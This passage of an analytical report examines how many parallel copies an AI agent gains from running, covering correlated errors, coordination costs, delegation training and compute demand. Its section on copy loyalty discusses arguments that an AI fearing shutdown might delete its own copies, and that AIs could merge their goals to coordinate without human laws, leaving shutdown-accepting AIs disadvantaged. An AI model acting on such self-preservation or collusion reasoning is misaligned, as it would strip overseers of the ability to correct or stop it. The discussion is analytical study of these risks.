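| Sets of changes submitted | 68,000 | 1,000 |
| Clashes between changes | more than 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Clashes in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Lines of code in the finished engine | 64,305 | 9,908 |

The old team had more clashes than submissions, partly because two copies would build the same component without knowing about each other. The team ended up with three versions of one package. Cursor fixed this by having the planning agents record their decisions in a shared place. The old team would have looked more productive if judged only by tokens or lines of code, though most of its work was waste.

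Cursor's earlier system built a web browser from scratch. Lin calls it a successful proof of concept that fell far short of polished software.

A team without clear roles can lose nearly all the benefit of extra copies. *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding* describes a team of 20 agents that did only the work of two or three. The agents had to lock shared files before changing them, and they held the locks too long or forgot to release them. When Cursor's engineers removed the locks, the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Separating planners from workers let hundreds of agents work on one project for weeks. A team of 20 that does the work of two or three has a λ between 0.2 and 0.4, well below Ord's estimate, so λ depends on how the team is organized as well as on the task.

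Carlini's compiler team avoided some of these problems with simple rules for claiming tasks. Its 16 agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions, about 125 each on average, so the project depended on handing work from one session to the next as well as sharing it among agents working at the same time.

Most companies had not adopted large teams of AI programmers by the spring of 2026. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that his company, Cognition, had more success when several agents contributed ideas but only one wrote the code. Copies that write code at the same time often make conflicting choices about style and unusual cases. Formal proofs have less of this problem because the proof checker Lean accepts any valid proof of a statement, whatever its style.

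### Varying only the number of copies

To measure what extra copies contribute, researchers have to give the same model the same problem and change only the size of the team. Park and colleagues did this with small teams and found that sharing results helped more as teams grew. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 copies of the same model build a computer game, and tested five models this way. With the older models, a smaller share of the copies' changes reached the finished game as teams grew. But the games were bad at every team size, so we can't tell from this experiment how much a larger team improves a good result.

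Such comparisons are hard to find for teams of thousands. Repeating the Navier–Stokes run with different team sizes would cost millions of dollars each time, and any model that has read the published proof would have an unfair advantage.

The November version of Fermat's Last Theorem would be a cheaper test, at about $80,000 in output tokens per run. 100 copies of the same model, each on its own virtual machine, would get the same 60 statements and 47 lemmas. They should take four to six days by Ord's estimate. If they finished in two days, that would mean most of the other 900 copies had contributed very little.

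## How many copies an agent would choose to run

An agent that can run any number of copies should keep adding them until the next one costs more than it contributes. Suppose one copy does $100 worth of work in a day and costs $10 to run, and n copies do n^λ times as much work as one. At λ = 0.5, the 25th copy adds $10.10 of work and the 26th adds $9.90, so the agent should stop at 25. The general rule is

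n = (λ × value / cost)^(1/(1 − λ)),

where the value and the cost are those of a single copy.

| λ | Best number of copies |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.7 | about 660 |
| 0.9 | about 3.5 billion |

λ usually falls as teams grow, so the last row isn't a forecast. But people who agree about the price of compute can still disagree by a factor of more than a hundred about the right number of copies. The rule also assumes that the agent has plenty of equally valuable work. If it has one small repair to make, it needs one copy whatever λ is.

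λ lumps together different problems. A copy adds little if it repeats the others' mistakes or takes up their time, and it could do harm if it stops working towards the agent's goal.

### Many opinions from one mind

Someone who wants a second opinion usually asks a different person, because the first is likely to make the same mistake again. Asking a copy of a model is more like asking the same person. If r is the average correlation between two copies' errors, the opinions of n copies are worth

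n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The statistician Leslie Kish used this formula in the 1960s for surveys, in which ten neighbours tell a pollster less than ten strangers do. It comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far off the average typically is. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n. With correlated errors, the variance falls only to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of its original size, because the part of the error that all the copies share doesn't shrink however many of them the agent asks.

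| Average correlation r | 10 copies count as | 100 copies count as | 10,000 copies count as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If the correlation between copies, r, is 0.1, a hundred copies are worth about nine independent ones, and adding another 9,900 raises that number by less than one. However many copies are run, it can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 here.

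Measured correlations are well above 0.1. In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three small open models answered each school mathematics question up to 32 times, and a majority vote decided the final answer. The correlation between a model's answers was about 0.45 to 0.6, so 32 answers counted as only 1.7 to 2.1 independent ones. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, was right 79% of the time with a single answer and 82% with 32, which took 32 times as many tokens. If its answers had been independent, the vote would have been right almost every time.

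The attempts in this experiment didn't influence each other, but their results were correlated because some questions were easier for the model than others. One answer is usually enough for an easy question. When the model nearly always gets a question wrong, a vote only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would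 almost never all be wrong together. Groups of people were about twice as independent, but the comparison favours people, because their majority answer was counted as correct and so most of them could never be wrong on the same question.

Improving models may not make their errors less correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that the more accurate ones had more strongly correlated errors. One possible reason is that good models no longer make the mistakes peculiar to each of them, so their remaining errors are on questions that other models also get wrong.

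The formula applies to opinions about the same question, and it can understate how useful copies are. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best model's 90.5%, yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. An agent that can check answers needs only one of them to be correct, so it could benefit from all 15. Copies that divide up a job, for example by proving different lemmas, don't need to be independent as long as they don't all choose the same part, so correlated errors limit them far less than they limit a vote.

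### When every copy has the same idea

Copies tend to choose the same work. In August 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which 30 agents running on the same model all started work on a computer game at once. Each could name its branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, and 18 of the 30 chose "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents each had to create something impressive on their own. More than half built either a program that draws realistic light or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

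An extra copy can even reduce what the others achieve. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and won't all run on the same model.

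Conformity also affects what a group learns from its members. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, which together showed that the other option was better. The group discussed the choice and then voted. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of Claude Mythos 5, the best model in the test, chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

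Many human groups fail in the same way, because members talk about what everyone already knows and give in to the apparent consensus. An agent can avoid the problem by giving one copy all the facts, if they fit into its context. If they don't, the agent may do better with a few copies that report everything to one decision-maker than with many that vote. The gap between Mythos 5 and the other models suggests this weakness could shrink quickly, though even Mythos 5 groups did clearly worse than one fully informed agent.

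### Making copies less alike

The easiest way to make copies differ is to give them different instructions. Yu and colleagues told a model to approach each question in eight ways, for example by algebra or by estimation. This reduced the correlation in 55 of 60 combinations of model and test, by 16% on average. A 16% reduction would lower r from 0.6 to 0.5 and raise the limit from 1.7 independent opinions to 2. Accuracy changed little and sometimes fell.

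In Kohli's experiment, rewording the question or making the models' answers more random had almost no effect. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, so the nine models counted as only 1.9 judges. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation between their errors would raise the original count from 2.2 judges to 3.5, but doesn't know how to do that.

Giving copies different work probably helps more than giving them different wording. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) includes the rules for 18 research agents that searched for unusual electronic states in layered materials. Each agent could choose a role, such as exploring new ideas or verifying results, and change it when the team needed something else. Before starting on a new family of materials, an agent had to read the others' open hypotheses. If another agent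 was already working on that family, the newcomer had to contact that agent or explain publicly why it was joining. About one message in five was supposed to criticise another agent's claim.

Such rules can prevent 18 agents from choosing the same project, but they can't give the agents knowledge that the model lacks. Copies are therefore likely to miss an error that comes from the model's training, however many of them review the work. To find such errors, an agent would do better to use an outside check, such as an experiment or a proof checker, than to ask more copies.

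### The cost of working together

If every agent on a team has to keep up with every other, the work of coordinating grows roughly with the square of the team's size, because n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 80 agents form 3,160.

Anthropic compared how different models work in teams of 10 to 80 copies on a game-building test. Each team had 12 hours, a forum and a shared store of code. Anthropic measured what fraction of the agents' proposed changes reached the main version, and how much the agents worked on files that others had also written.

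| Models | Changes that reached the main version | Work on shared files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | few in large teams | some |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | most | very little |
| Sonnet 5 | most | much more |

With 80 agents, the two oldest models proposed 876 and 980 changes and abandoned many of them because they conflicted with other changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by working mostly on their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five, worked on shared files and still got most of its changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

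These results suggest that the best team size depends on the model, and that Sonnet 5 could make use of more copies than Opus 4.6 on a job with many connected parts. They don't show the best size for either model, because an accepted change isn't necessarily useful.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) looked directly for the best team size in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*. The title refers to a 1975 book by Fred Brooks, who argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. They had teams of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16, 24 and 32 agents build eight small web applications, such as an online shop and a library catalogue, using the same model and instructions throughout. Token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. Total token use rose with every increase in team size.

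Wu and colleagues treat eight as the most efficient size, but this is easy to misread. An agent that wanted to spend as few tokens as possible would use a team of one. Tokens per agent matter more for speed, because if all the agents write at the same time, the number of tokens each has to write determines when the team finishes. A simple model gives the same pattern. Suppose a job takes 64,000 tokens, which the agents share equally, and each agent also uses 1,000 tokens to keep up with each of its colleagues:

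| Agents | Tokens per agent | Total tokens | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64,000 | 64,000 | 1 |
| 4 | 19,000 | 76,000 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 15,000 | 120,000 | 4.3 |
| 16 | 19,000 | 304,000 | 3.4 |
| 32 | 33,000 | 1,056,000 | 1.9 |

Eight agents finish first, but four are nearly as fast and use far fewer tokens. An agent that pays for its compute would probably choose four, and wouldn't choose more than eight even if it were in a hurry. Consistent with Brooks's law, 16 agents take as long as four, and they use four times as many tokens.

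In this model, the size of the fastest team grows with the square root of the size of the job, so a job 100 times as large could use about 80 agents instead of eight. Wu and colleagues' applications were tiny compared with a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so their result doesn't mean that eight is a general limit. Their measure also leaves out the quality of the finished programs.

If everyone reports to one coordinator, a team of eighty agents needs 79 links instead of 3,160. This saves tokens, but the coordinator has to deal with all 79 colleagues. At 1,000 tokens per colleague, it needs 79,000 tokens, and the others may have to wait for it. Large human organisations solve this problem with layers of managers, and AI teams can do the same.

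Wu and colleagues tested a team with a coordinator and specialised roles on five applications. The team completed 86% of the required functions on average, compared with 82% for Claude Code working as a single agent. It used about as many tokens as Claude Code but took 34% longer. With only five small jobs, a four-point difference could easily be luck, so an agent with work like this has little reason to start a team.

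### Would the copies stay loyal?

Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI may have reason to fear its copies, not just to find them wasteful. People could create a powerful AI whose goals conflict with theirs, and he argues that an AI that builds a more capable successor faces the same danger. He imagines an AI that learned in training to value bending metal into paperclips. It trains a successor with the same reward for making paperclips, but the successor discovers that casting them is more efficient and comes to value casting. The two then compete for metal, and the successor is likely to win.

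An exact copy avoids this problem because it has the same weights and therefore the same learned goals. But Salib points out that identical goals can still conflict if they refer to the agent itself. For example, an AI that wants to maximize the metal it bends itself would compete for metal with a copy that has the same goal. He expects such goals to be common because training usually rewards an AI only for its own actions. He adds that large groups, like companies and governments, often behave in ways their members wouldn't choose.

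The simplest reply is that an AI's goals can be about the world rather than about itself. If an AI and its copy both want as many paperclips as possible, no matter who makes them, they are allies. Salib accepts this in a footnote, so the dispute is about which kind of goal training produces. His argument for self-centred goals is strongest for a system that always trains alone. Developers can also reward a team for its joint result, which gives each member a reason to help the others. We don't know how reliably either kind of training determines what a model values when it runs unsupervised.

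Wei Dai, who writes about AI and decision theory, suggested another solution in a comment on Salib's essay. The AI could forbid its copies to make further copies and delete each one after a short time or at the end of its task, so their goals would have little time to drift apart. Dai considers this safe enough for an AI that faces competition or fears being shut down. Salib replied that some improvements are less risky than others, but that it is hard to be certain which, and that the safer ones are less likely to transform what the AI can do. Deleting a copy also erases anything it learned but did not write down.

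If a copy would earn an agent a net $90 and a disloyal one would do $1 million of damage, the copy is worth starting only if the chance of disloyalty is below about one in 11,000. Copies with the same weights may turn disloyal for the same reason, so an agent that has safely run ten can't treat the next thousand as independent risks. It might run them safely for years until some new situation turns them all disloyal at once.

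There is little direct evidence about whether copies would be loyal. Exact copies should be able to predict each other easily, which Salib lists as one way AIs could cooperate. But in Anthropic's version of the prisoner's dilemma, where players do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat, the agents predictably adopted the same strategy and all cheated at the same time. Copies given conflicting instructions have also worked against each other. Neither result shows that copies with a shared task would turn against the agent that started them.

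Even agents whose goals have diverged may not need to fight. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a 2019 forum post, Dai argues that AIs could merge into a single agent by combining their utility functions, the rules by which they rank outcomes. Suppose one AI wants to prove theorems and another wants to design medicines, and each has 50 chips. If each would lose 10 chips by fighting, both do better by creating one agent that has all 100 and gives equal weight to both goals. Merging is trivial for exact copies that care only about the state of the world, because they already have the same utility function.

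Dai concludes that AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people can't count on sharing the protection of such laws. Dai also concludes that an AI that lets people shut it down may be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which would put the safer AI at a disadvantage.

But merging requires each AI to know the other's real goals and to check that the new agent has the agreed mixture of them. Today's language models don't contain a utility function that another model could read. As Salib points out, goals learned in training are spread across billions of weights that nobody can fully interpret. The easy coordination Dai describes may therefore have to wait until AIs' goals can be reliably read, and the inability to read them is also what makes Salib's AI afraid of successors.

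### What a model learns to choose

Most agents don't yet work out for themselves how many copies to run. In August 2025 Epoch AI noted that the prompts for Claude Research, Anthropic's research assistant, specified how many helpers to start for each type of question. Epoch predicted that developers would instead train models to choose the number, partly to stop them from launching 50 agents for a simple task.

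The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI in which a lead agent can start helpers, give each of them part of a task and use their results. The lead agent decides whether and when to start helpers, and how many. According to the announcement on Kimi's website, it can use up to 100 helpers, which together can take up to 1,500 steps.

During training, the lead agent tries many tasks and receives a numerical reward after each. The reward has three parts:

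reward = w1 × launching helpers + w2 × share of subtasks finished + quality of the final result.

The first part is a bonus for launching helpers. It counters a failure that Moonshot calls "serial collapse", in which the lead agent does everything itself. Early in training the agent's attempts at delegation often go badly, so without the bonus it may stop delegating before it has learned to do it well. But the bonus creates the opposite failure, "spurious parallelism", in which the lead agent launches many helpers without dividing the task sensibly. The second part counters this by rewarding only subtasks that the helpers finish. Moonshot gradually reduces the weights w1 and w2 to zero, so by the end of training only the final result counts.

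Moonshot trains only the lead agent and runs the helpers on earlier, frozen versions of the model, because it is hard to tell from a team's final answer which member deserves credit. Some helpers may do badly even when the team answers correctly, and a wrong answer may be the fault of a single helper or of the lead agent.

The training also limits how long a task may take, measured in "critical steps". These are the lead agent's own steps plus those of the slowest helper, added up over every stage of the work. Suppose the lead agent takes one step to start three helpers, which need 20, 12 and 8 steps, and then one more step to combine their results. That makes 42 steps in total but only 22 critical steps. Dividing the 8-step job between two helpers doesn't reduce the critical steps, because the lead agent still has to wait for the 20-step job. Dividing the 20-step job into two equal halves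 reduces them to 14, because the slowest helper then takes 12 steps. Critical steps are much like the serial depth in Brent's bound, and limiting them trains the lead agent to look for the part of the work that delays the rest.

Moonshot never told the model to work in parallel, but it chose training tasks that were hard for one agent to finish within the limit, such as searching many independent sources. As training progressed, the lead agent used more helpers at once and its accuracy rose. Moonshot then compared the trained team with the same model working alone:

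| Test | Single agent | With helpers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test of large tasks | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the team reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent. If the team used ten helpers at a time, a speedup of 4.5 would correspond to a λ of about 0.65, within the range Ord estimated. If it used 100, λ would be only 0.33. These tasks suit a team because web searches rarely depend on each other, and Moonshot designed its own test to reward dividing the work.

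The results show that a model can learn to delegate, but not that it learns to choose the number of copies that uses computing power most efficiently. A hundred helpers that each take 20 steps count as 20 critical steps, the same as one helper. The reward also includes no penalty for tokens, so extra helpers reduce the lead agent's reward only if they slow the team down or spoil the result. An agent trained this way would tend to run more copies than one penalized for each copy. Developers could change that by subtracting a penalty for all the helpers' tokens from the reward.

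## Whether cheaper thinking raises total computing use

People and companies pay for nearly all the AI copies running today, and the price of the same amount of thinking falls every year. A buyer who can get the same work for less can keep the savings or order more. Millions of buyers' choices help determine whether more efficient AI leaves chips idle or leads the world to build more.

### Jevons's coal argument

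In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would use up Britain's coal faster. An engine that burns less coal for the same work makes the work cheaper, so factory owners start using engines for jobs that weren't worth doing before. In Scottish ironmaking, the coal needed per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former amount, yet total coal consumption rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863, so iron output must have risen more than thirtyfold. Efficiency wasn't the only cause, since Britain was also building railways and would have needed a lot more iron anyway.

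When an efficiency gain leads people to use more, economists call the increase a rebound effect. If total use of the resource ends up higher than before the gain, they call it the Jevons paradox. Whether the paradox occurs depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose a company buys 1,000 units of thinking a day at 10 cents each, and the price halves. If it then buys 1,500 units, its daily spending falls from $100 to $75, and its elasticity of demand is below one. If it buys 2,000, it still spends $100, and its elasticity is exactly one. If it buys 3,000, it spends $150, and its elasticity is above one.

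In the earlier model of a single agent, the elasticity is zero if the agent needs a fixed result, one if it has logarithmic returns, and two if it has square-root returns.

### Thinking, money and chips

The company that buys 3,000 units gets three times as much thinking for one and a half times the money. To know how many chips work for it, we also have to know why the price fell. Suppose the original 1,000 units took 20 chips, which drew 20 kilowatts:

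| Why the price halved | Chips for 3,000 units | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better software needs half the chip time per unit | 30 | 30 kW |
| New chips do four times the work for twice the price and the same power | 15 | 15 kW |
| The seller accepts a lower profit | 60 | 60 kW |

With the new chips, the company does three times as much thinking and uses a quarter less electricity. Real chips have sometimes improved by more than this. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its previous generation, the H200, though that is a manufacturer's best case. Where it applies, buyers' electricity use would rise only if they wanted more than 20 times as much thinking.

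### What has grown, and how fast

Thinking is growing fastest, at least when measured in tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* cites estimates that Google was handling 1.2 billion tokens a second by spring 2026, and the whole world about 5 billion. Both totals were growing about tenfold a year. The world total is roughly 50,000 tokens a day per person, though much of this is text that models read rather than write.

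Spending is growing more slowly. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that leading AI developers' revenue has recently grown about fivefold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's own spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Computing hardware is growing more slowly still, but the rate depends on the measure. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute, counted in operations on 8-bit numbers, had grown 2.6-fold. The figures differ because faster memory lets a chip run more agents without doing arithmetic any faster. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents an index for such comparisons that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By these figures, each unit of raw compute could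 run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

Energy use is probably growing slowest. Drawing on Epoch AI's hardware data, jyn (2026) estimates in the blog post *tokens too cheap to meter* that operations per unit of energy double about every two years. If that holds for the chips now in use, a 2.6-fold increase in raw compute would need about 1.8 times as much power. In January 2026, The Decoder reported Epoch AI's estimate that the AI chips it tracks already need more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses.

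If tokens grow tenfold while the capacity to run agents grows 4.6-fold, the average token must use less than half as much capacity as it did a year before, unless many chips used to sit idle. Smaller models could explain this, as could stored text that a model doesn't have to process again. So a tenfold rise in tokens is a poor guide to how much computing has grown.

All these totals have risen while thinking became much cheaper, as Jevons would have expected. But AI companies, like the Scottish ironmasters, had other reasons to expand. Their models improved over the same period, and they bought chips in advance for customers they hoped to have. To find out how much the lower price contributed, we need to know how buyers respond when only the price changes.

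### How buyers respond to price

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated this from sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often sell the same model there at different prices. The researchers measured how each company's daily sales changed with its price and found an elasticity just above one. They concluded that there is "limited scope" for the Jevons paradox in the short run. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, the blogger whoisnnamdi found an elasticity of almost exactly one, and that price explained only 18% of the variation in a model's token sales.

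With an elasticity of one, a more efficient method would leave total compute unchanged if sellers passed on the whole saving. But the estimate probably exaggerates how much the market responds in the short run. If three companies sell the same model and one cuts its price by 10%, its sales may rise by 11%, but total use may barely change because many of the new customers came from the other two. This is one reason Demirer and colleagues doubt that lower prices quickly raise total spending.

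Over several years, the estimate could be wrong in the opposite direction, because a study of daily price changes can't detect slow responses. A developer can switch to a cheaper seller in a day, but designing a product that depends on cheap thinking takes months, and customers take longer still to reorganise their work around it. Jevons's example from Scotland covers 33 years.

Nobody has settled what counts as the price. Demirer and colleagues found that models as good as the best of 2023 became about 1,000 times cheaper, but the average price buyers paid per token stayed roughly the same, apparently because they used much of the saving to move to better models. Measured per token, the price hardly changed while use rose sharply, so a lower price can't explain the rise. Measured for a fixed level of performance, the price fell by a median factor of 50 a year, and a tenfold rise in tokens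 implies an elasticity of about 0.6. Spending should then have fallen by four fifths, but it rose several times over. This second calculation fails because it treats a token from a 2026 model as the same product as a token from an older one.

Buyers seem to have wanted more thinking because it got better at the same price per token. That is good evidence that smarter AI can raise demand for computing, but weaker evidence for Jevons's argument, which was about getting the same thing for less.

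### When every chip is already busy

A shortage of chips can prevent total computing use from rising, even if buyers want more. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, far more slowly than the number of tokens. It warned that a "compute crunch" was likely, especially for agents that read long documents or large programs. The price of the largest models would then rise, and everyday users would move to smaller ones. Anthropic had already lowered its customers' usage limits at busy times.

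If every chip is already busy, a more efficient model allows more thinking without changing how many chips are running. It can raise total computing use later if the profits lead companies to build more chip factories and data centres.

Researchers also quickly find new uses for idle chips. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI moved its Astra model to more secure research systems because it might have dangerous hacking skills. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power allotted to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Researchers gave 17.2% more to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The cause was a restriction rather than an efficiency gain, and it affected only one company for a week. But researchers would probably also reuse chips freed by a better method, at least while so many of them want more.

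### Enough chips for hundreds of millions of agents

The shortage may not last. Li and Bye estimate that the computing hardware made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models available in October 2026. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model.

They started with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They used projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 the industry could produce, then multiplied that total by the number of agents one chip can run at once.

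Agents don't sleep or take weekends off, so each one works as many hours a week as 4.2 full-time employees. On the best models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion employees.

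These figures describe how many agents the hardware could run. The number actually run may be lower, because delays in building data centres could keep chips in storage and developers need much of the hardware for training and experiments. An hour of an agent's work may be worth more or less than an hour of a person's, because agents work faster but vary in quality.

Li and Bye mainly ask whether there will be enough useful work. If AI companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach an annual rate of about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if only 20% of the hardware served paying customers at current prices, that share would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Demand would have to grow much faster than it has, or companies would have more agents than they could sell at those prices.

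They could still sell the extra capacity by charging less. If buyers would spend $1 trillion in total at any price (an elasticity of one), prices would have to fall by 60% to 80% to keep that fifth of the hardware busy. The agents would have work, but the companies that paid for the chips might lose a lot of money and order fewer next time. So a glut would probably raise computing use at first and limit it later.

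### Why demand might level off

Cheaper agents aren't much use to a company whose staff can't check the extra work. If a reviewer needs an hour to decide whether a finished job is good enough, they can check eight jobs in an eight-hour day, whether the agents cost $100 a job or nothing. Once the agents finish eight jobs a day per reviewer, a lower price gives the company no reason to run more of them. The reviewer limits output in the same way that, under Amdahl's law, the serial part of a program limits how much extra processors can speed it up.

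The Japanese internet company Rakuten has run into this limit. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that Rakuten's agents close issues about ten times as fast as before, but that its progress depends increasingly on people making the final decisions, which require judgment that more agents don't provide.

Yet the number of tasks Rakuten takes on keeps rising. Yusuke Kaji, who runs its business AI, says Claude Fable 5 checks its own work well enough that he can hand over a whole task overnight instead of dividing it into small pieces. If one review covers a larger job, the same reviewer can keep more agents busy. Anthropic published this account to promote its model, so it may overstate how much the review bottleneck has eased.

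OpenAI sets no limit on its staff's use of AI, so its researchers show how much thinking people use when price hardly matters to them. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day at public prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. The research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. This use is large but far from unlimited, perhaps partly because the agents still need attention. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, OpenAI found that more than half needed someone to step in at least once.

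The gap between the median researcher and the heaviest users suggests that people's attention doesn't set a fixed limit on how much computing they use. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June, among staff who regularly used the company's coding agent, the top 1% ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day. People who learn to supervise several agents at once can evidently use much more computing than their colleagues.

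Demand for compute could also level off because many jobs don't need the best model. In the OpenRouter data, programmers used models close to the best available, while people used much weaker ones for translation and role-play. Even at the 90th percentile, tokens came from models well below the top. Rakuten reserves Fable 5 for work where its extra ability changes the result. A translator who is happy with a small model will need fewer chips as that model becomes more efficient, unless the number of documents grows at least as fast. jyn expects that model quality and access, rather than the number of tokens people can afford, will soon limit AI use.

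Some of the present demand may not reflect any need. Meta linked employees' performance reviews to how many tokens they used, according to *Tokenmaxxing is dead, long live tokenmaxxing* (theahura, 2026). A friend at the company told the blogger about simply having two agents talk to each other. This account is second-hand, but it also matters for forecasts of demand. Epoch AI used the 60 trillion tokens that Meta's employees used in one month to estimate how many the world's software engineers would want if they all used AI as heavily. If Meta's staff wasted a good part of those tokens, the lower end of the estimate is too high.

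### The 124-fold rise at OpenAI

The most striking evidence that demand should level off is Naam's comparison of a 124-fold rise in tokens per OpenAI researcher with a 60% rise in experiments. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) takes OpenAI's data as a sign that AI has so far done little to speed up its own improvement. The figures probably come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), but its text gives neither number, so Naam presumably worked them out from the charts.

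The 124-fold rise is less dramatic than it sounds because it started from a very low base. On the chart that Willison reproduces, the median researcher's daily use stays close to $0 in February, reaches about $150 in June and climbs to about $600 in late August. A rise to $620 is 124-fold from $5 but only 31-fold from $20, and $5 and $20 are hard to tell apart on a scale that runs to $700. With the smaller multiple, doubling the tokens would bring about 10% more experiments instead of 7%. The exact multiple is therefore doubtful, but the response in experiments is small either way.

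The comparison has other problems. The chart measures tokens in dollars, so it also rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model. OpenAI counts experiments per active experimenter, but the group it calls researchers includes managers and people who build infrastructure. It also says the compute available for experiments grew significantly, which could have raised the number of experiments even without agents. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that 3.1 days of agent work per human workday doesn't imply 3.1 times as much research.

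But agents can still be a good deal when the ratio is poor. Suppose a researcher costs the company $3,000 a day. To get 60% more experiments by hiring, it would have to spend another $1,800 a day for each researcher it already has. If agents produce the same increase for $600, they cost a third as much as hiring, even though token use rose 124-fold.

The next doubling looks much worse. By Naam's figures, another $600 a day brings 7% more experiments. The company could get the same increase for about $250 a day by hiring 7% more researchers and giving each of them $600 worth of tokens a day. If experiments were all that mattered, OpenAI should have stopped increasing its use of agents before it reached $600 a day.

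In October, Epoch AI estimated that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was still growing and had recently been doubling about once a month. Perhaps they were using too many tokens, which is easy to do when they don't pay for them. Or perhaps they were getting benefits that don't show up in the number of experiments. Agents also monitor training runs and fix faults, and OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of its main support channels. Experiments may also be larger or better designed than they were in February. We would need a measure of the research itself to decide between these explanations, and OpenAI says such measures are hard to develop.

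### From buyers' demand to an AI's own

Total demand for computing can rise even when each user needs less. Suppose ten companies use 100 units of computing each. Then the price halves, a better model does each company's work with 50 units, and twenty more companies start buying 50 units each. Total use rises from 1,000 units to 1,500, even though each of the original companies uses half as much as before. We might wrongly conclude from the total alone that smarter minds want more computation for themselves.

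Buyers also face limits that an AI with its own goals might not. A company stops adding agents when its staff can't review any more work, whereas an AI trying to prove theorems could use a proof checker and keep adding agents. But an AI that needed laboratory experiments, for example, would still have to wait for the results, however little computing power its thinking took.

Buyers' choices show where extra thinking is useful. Programmers keep paying for models near the frontier, which suggests that better thinking is still valuable in their work, while translators seem to reach a point where more of it makes little difference. An AI doing the same jobs would probably find much the same, because the difference depends on the work, not on who buys the thinking. But sales figures can't show how much an AI cares about better results.

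A more direct test would give agents a budget to spend on tokens or on something else that helps with their goal, then change the price of tokens and measure how many they buy. The resulting elasticity would measure how strongly an agent responds to the price, not how much it wants. An agent trained like Moonshot's, with no penalty for using tokens, might launch a hundred helpers at any price it could afford. Its elasticity would be zero, as would that of an agent that needs one small repair and never wants a second helper.

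## What this means for forecasts of AI progress

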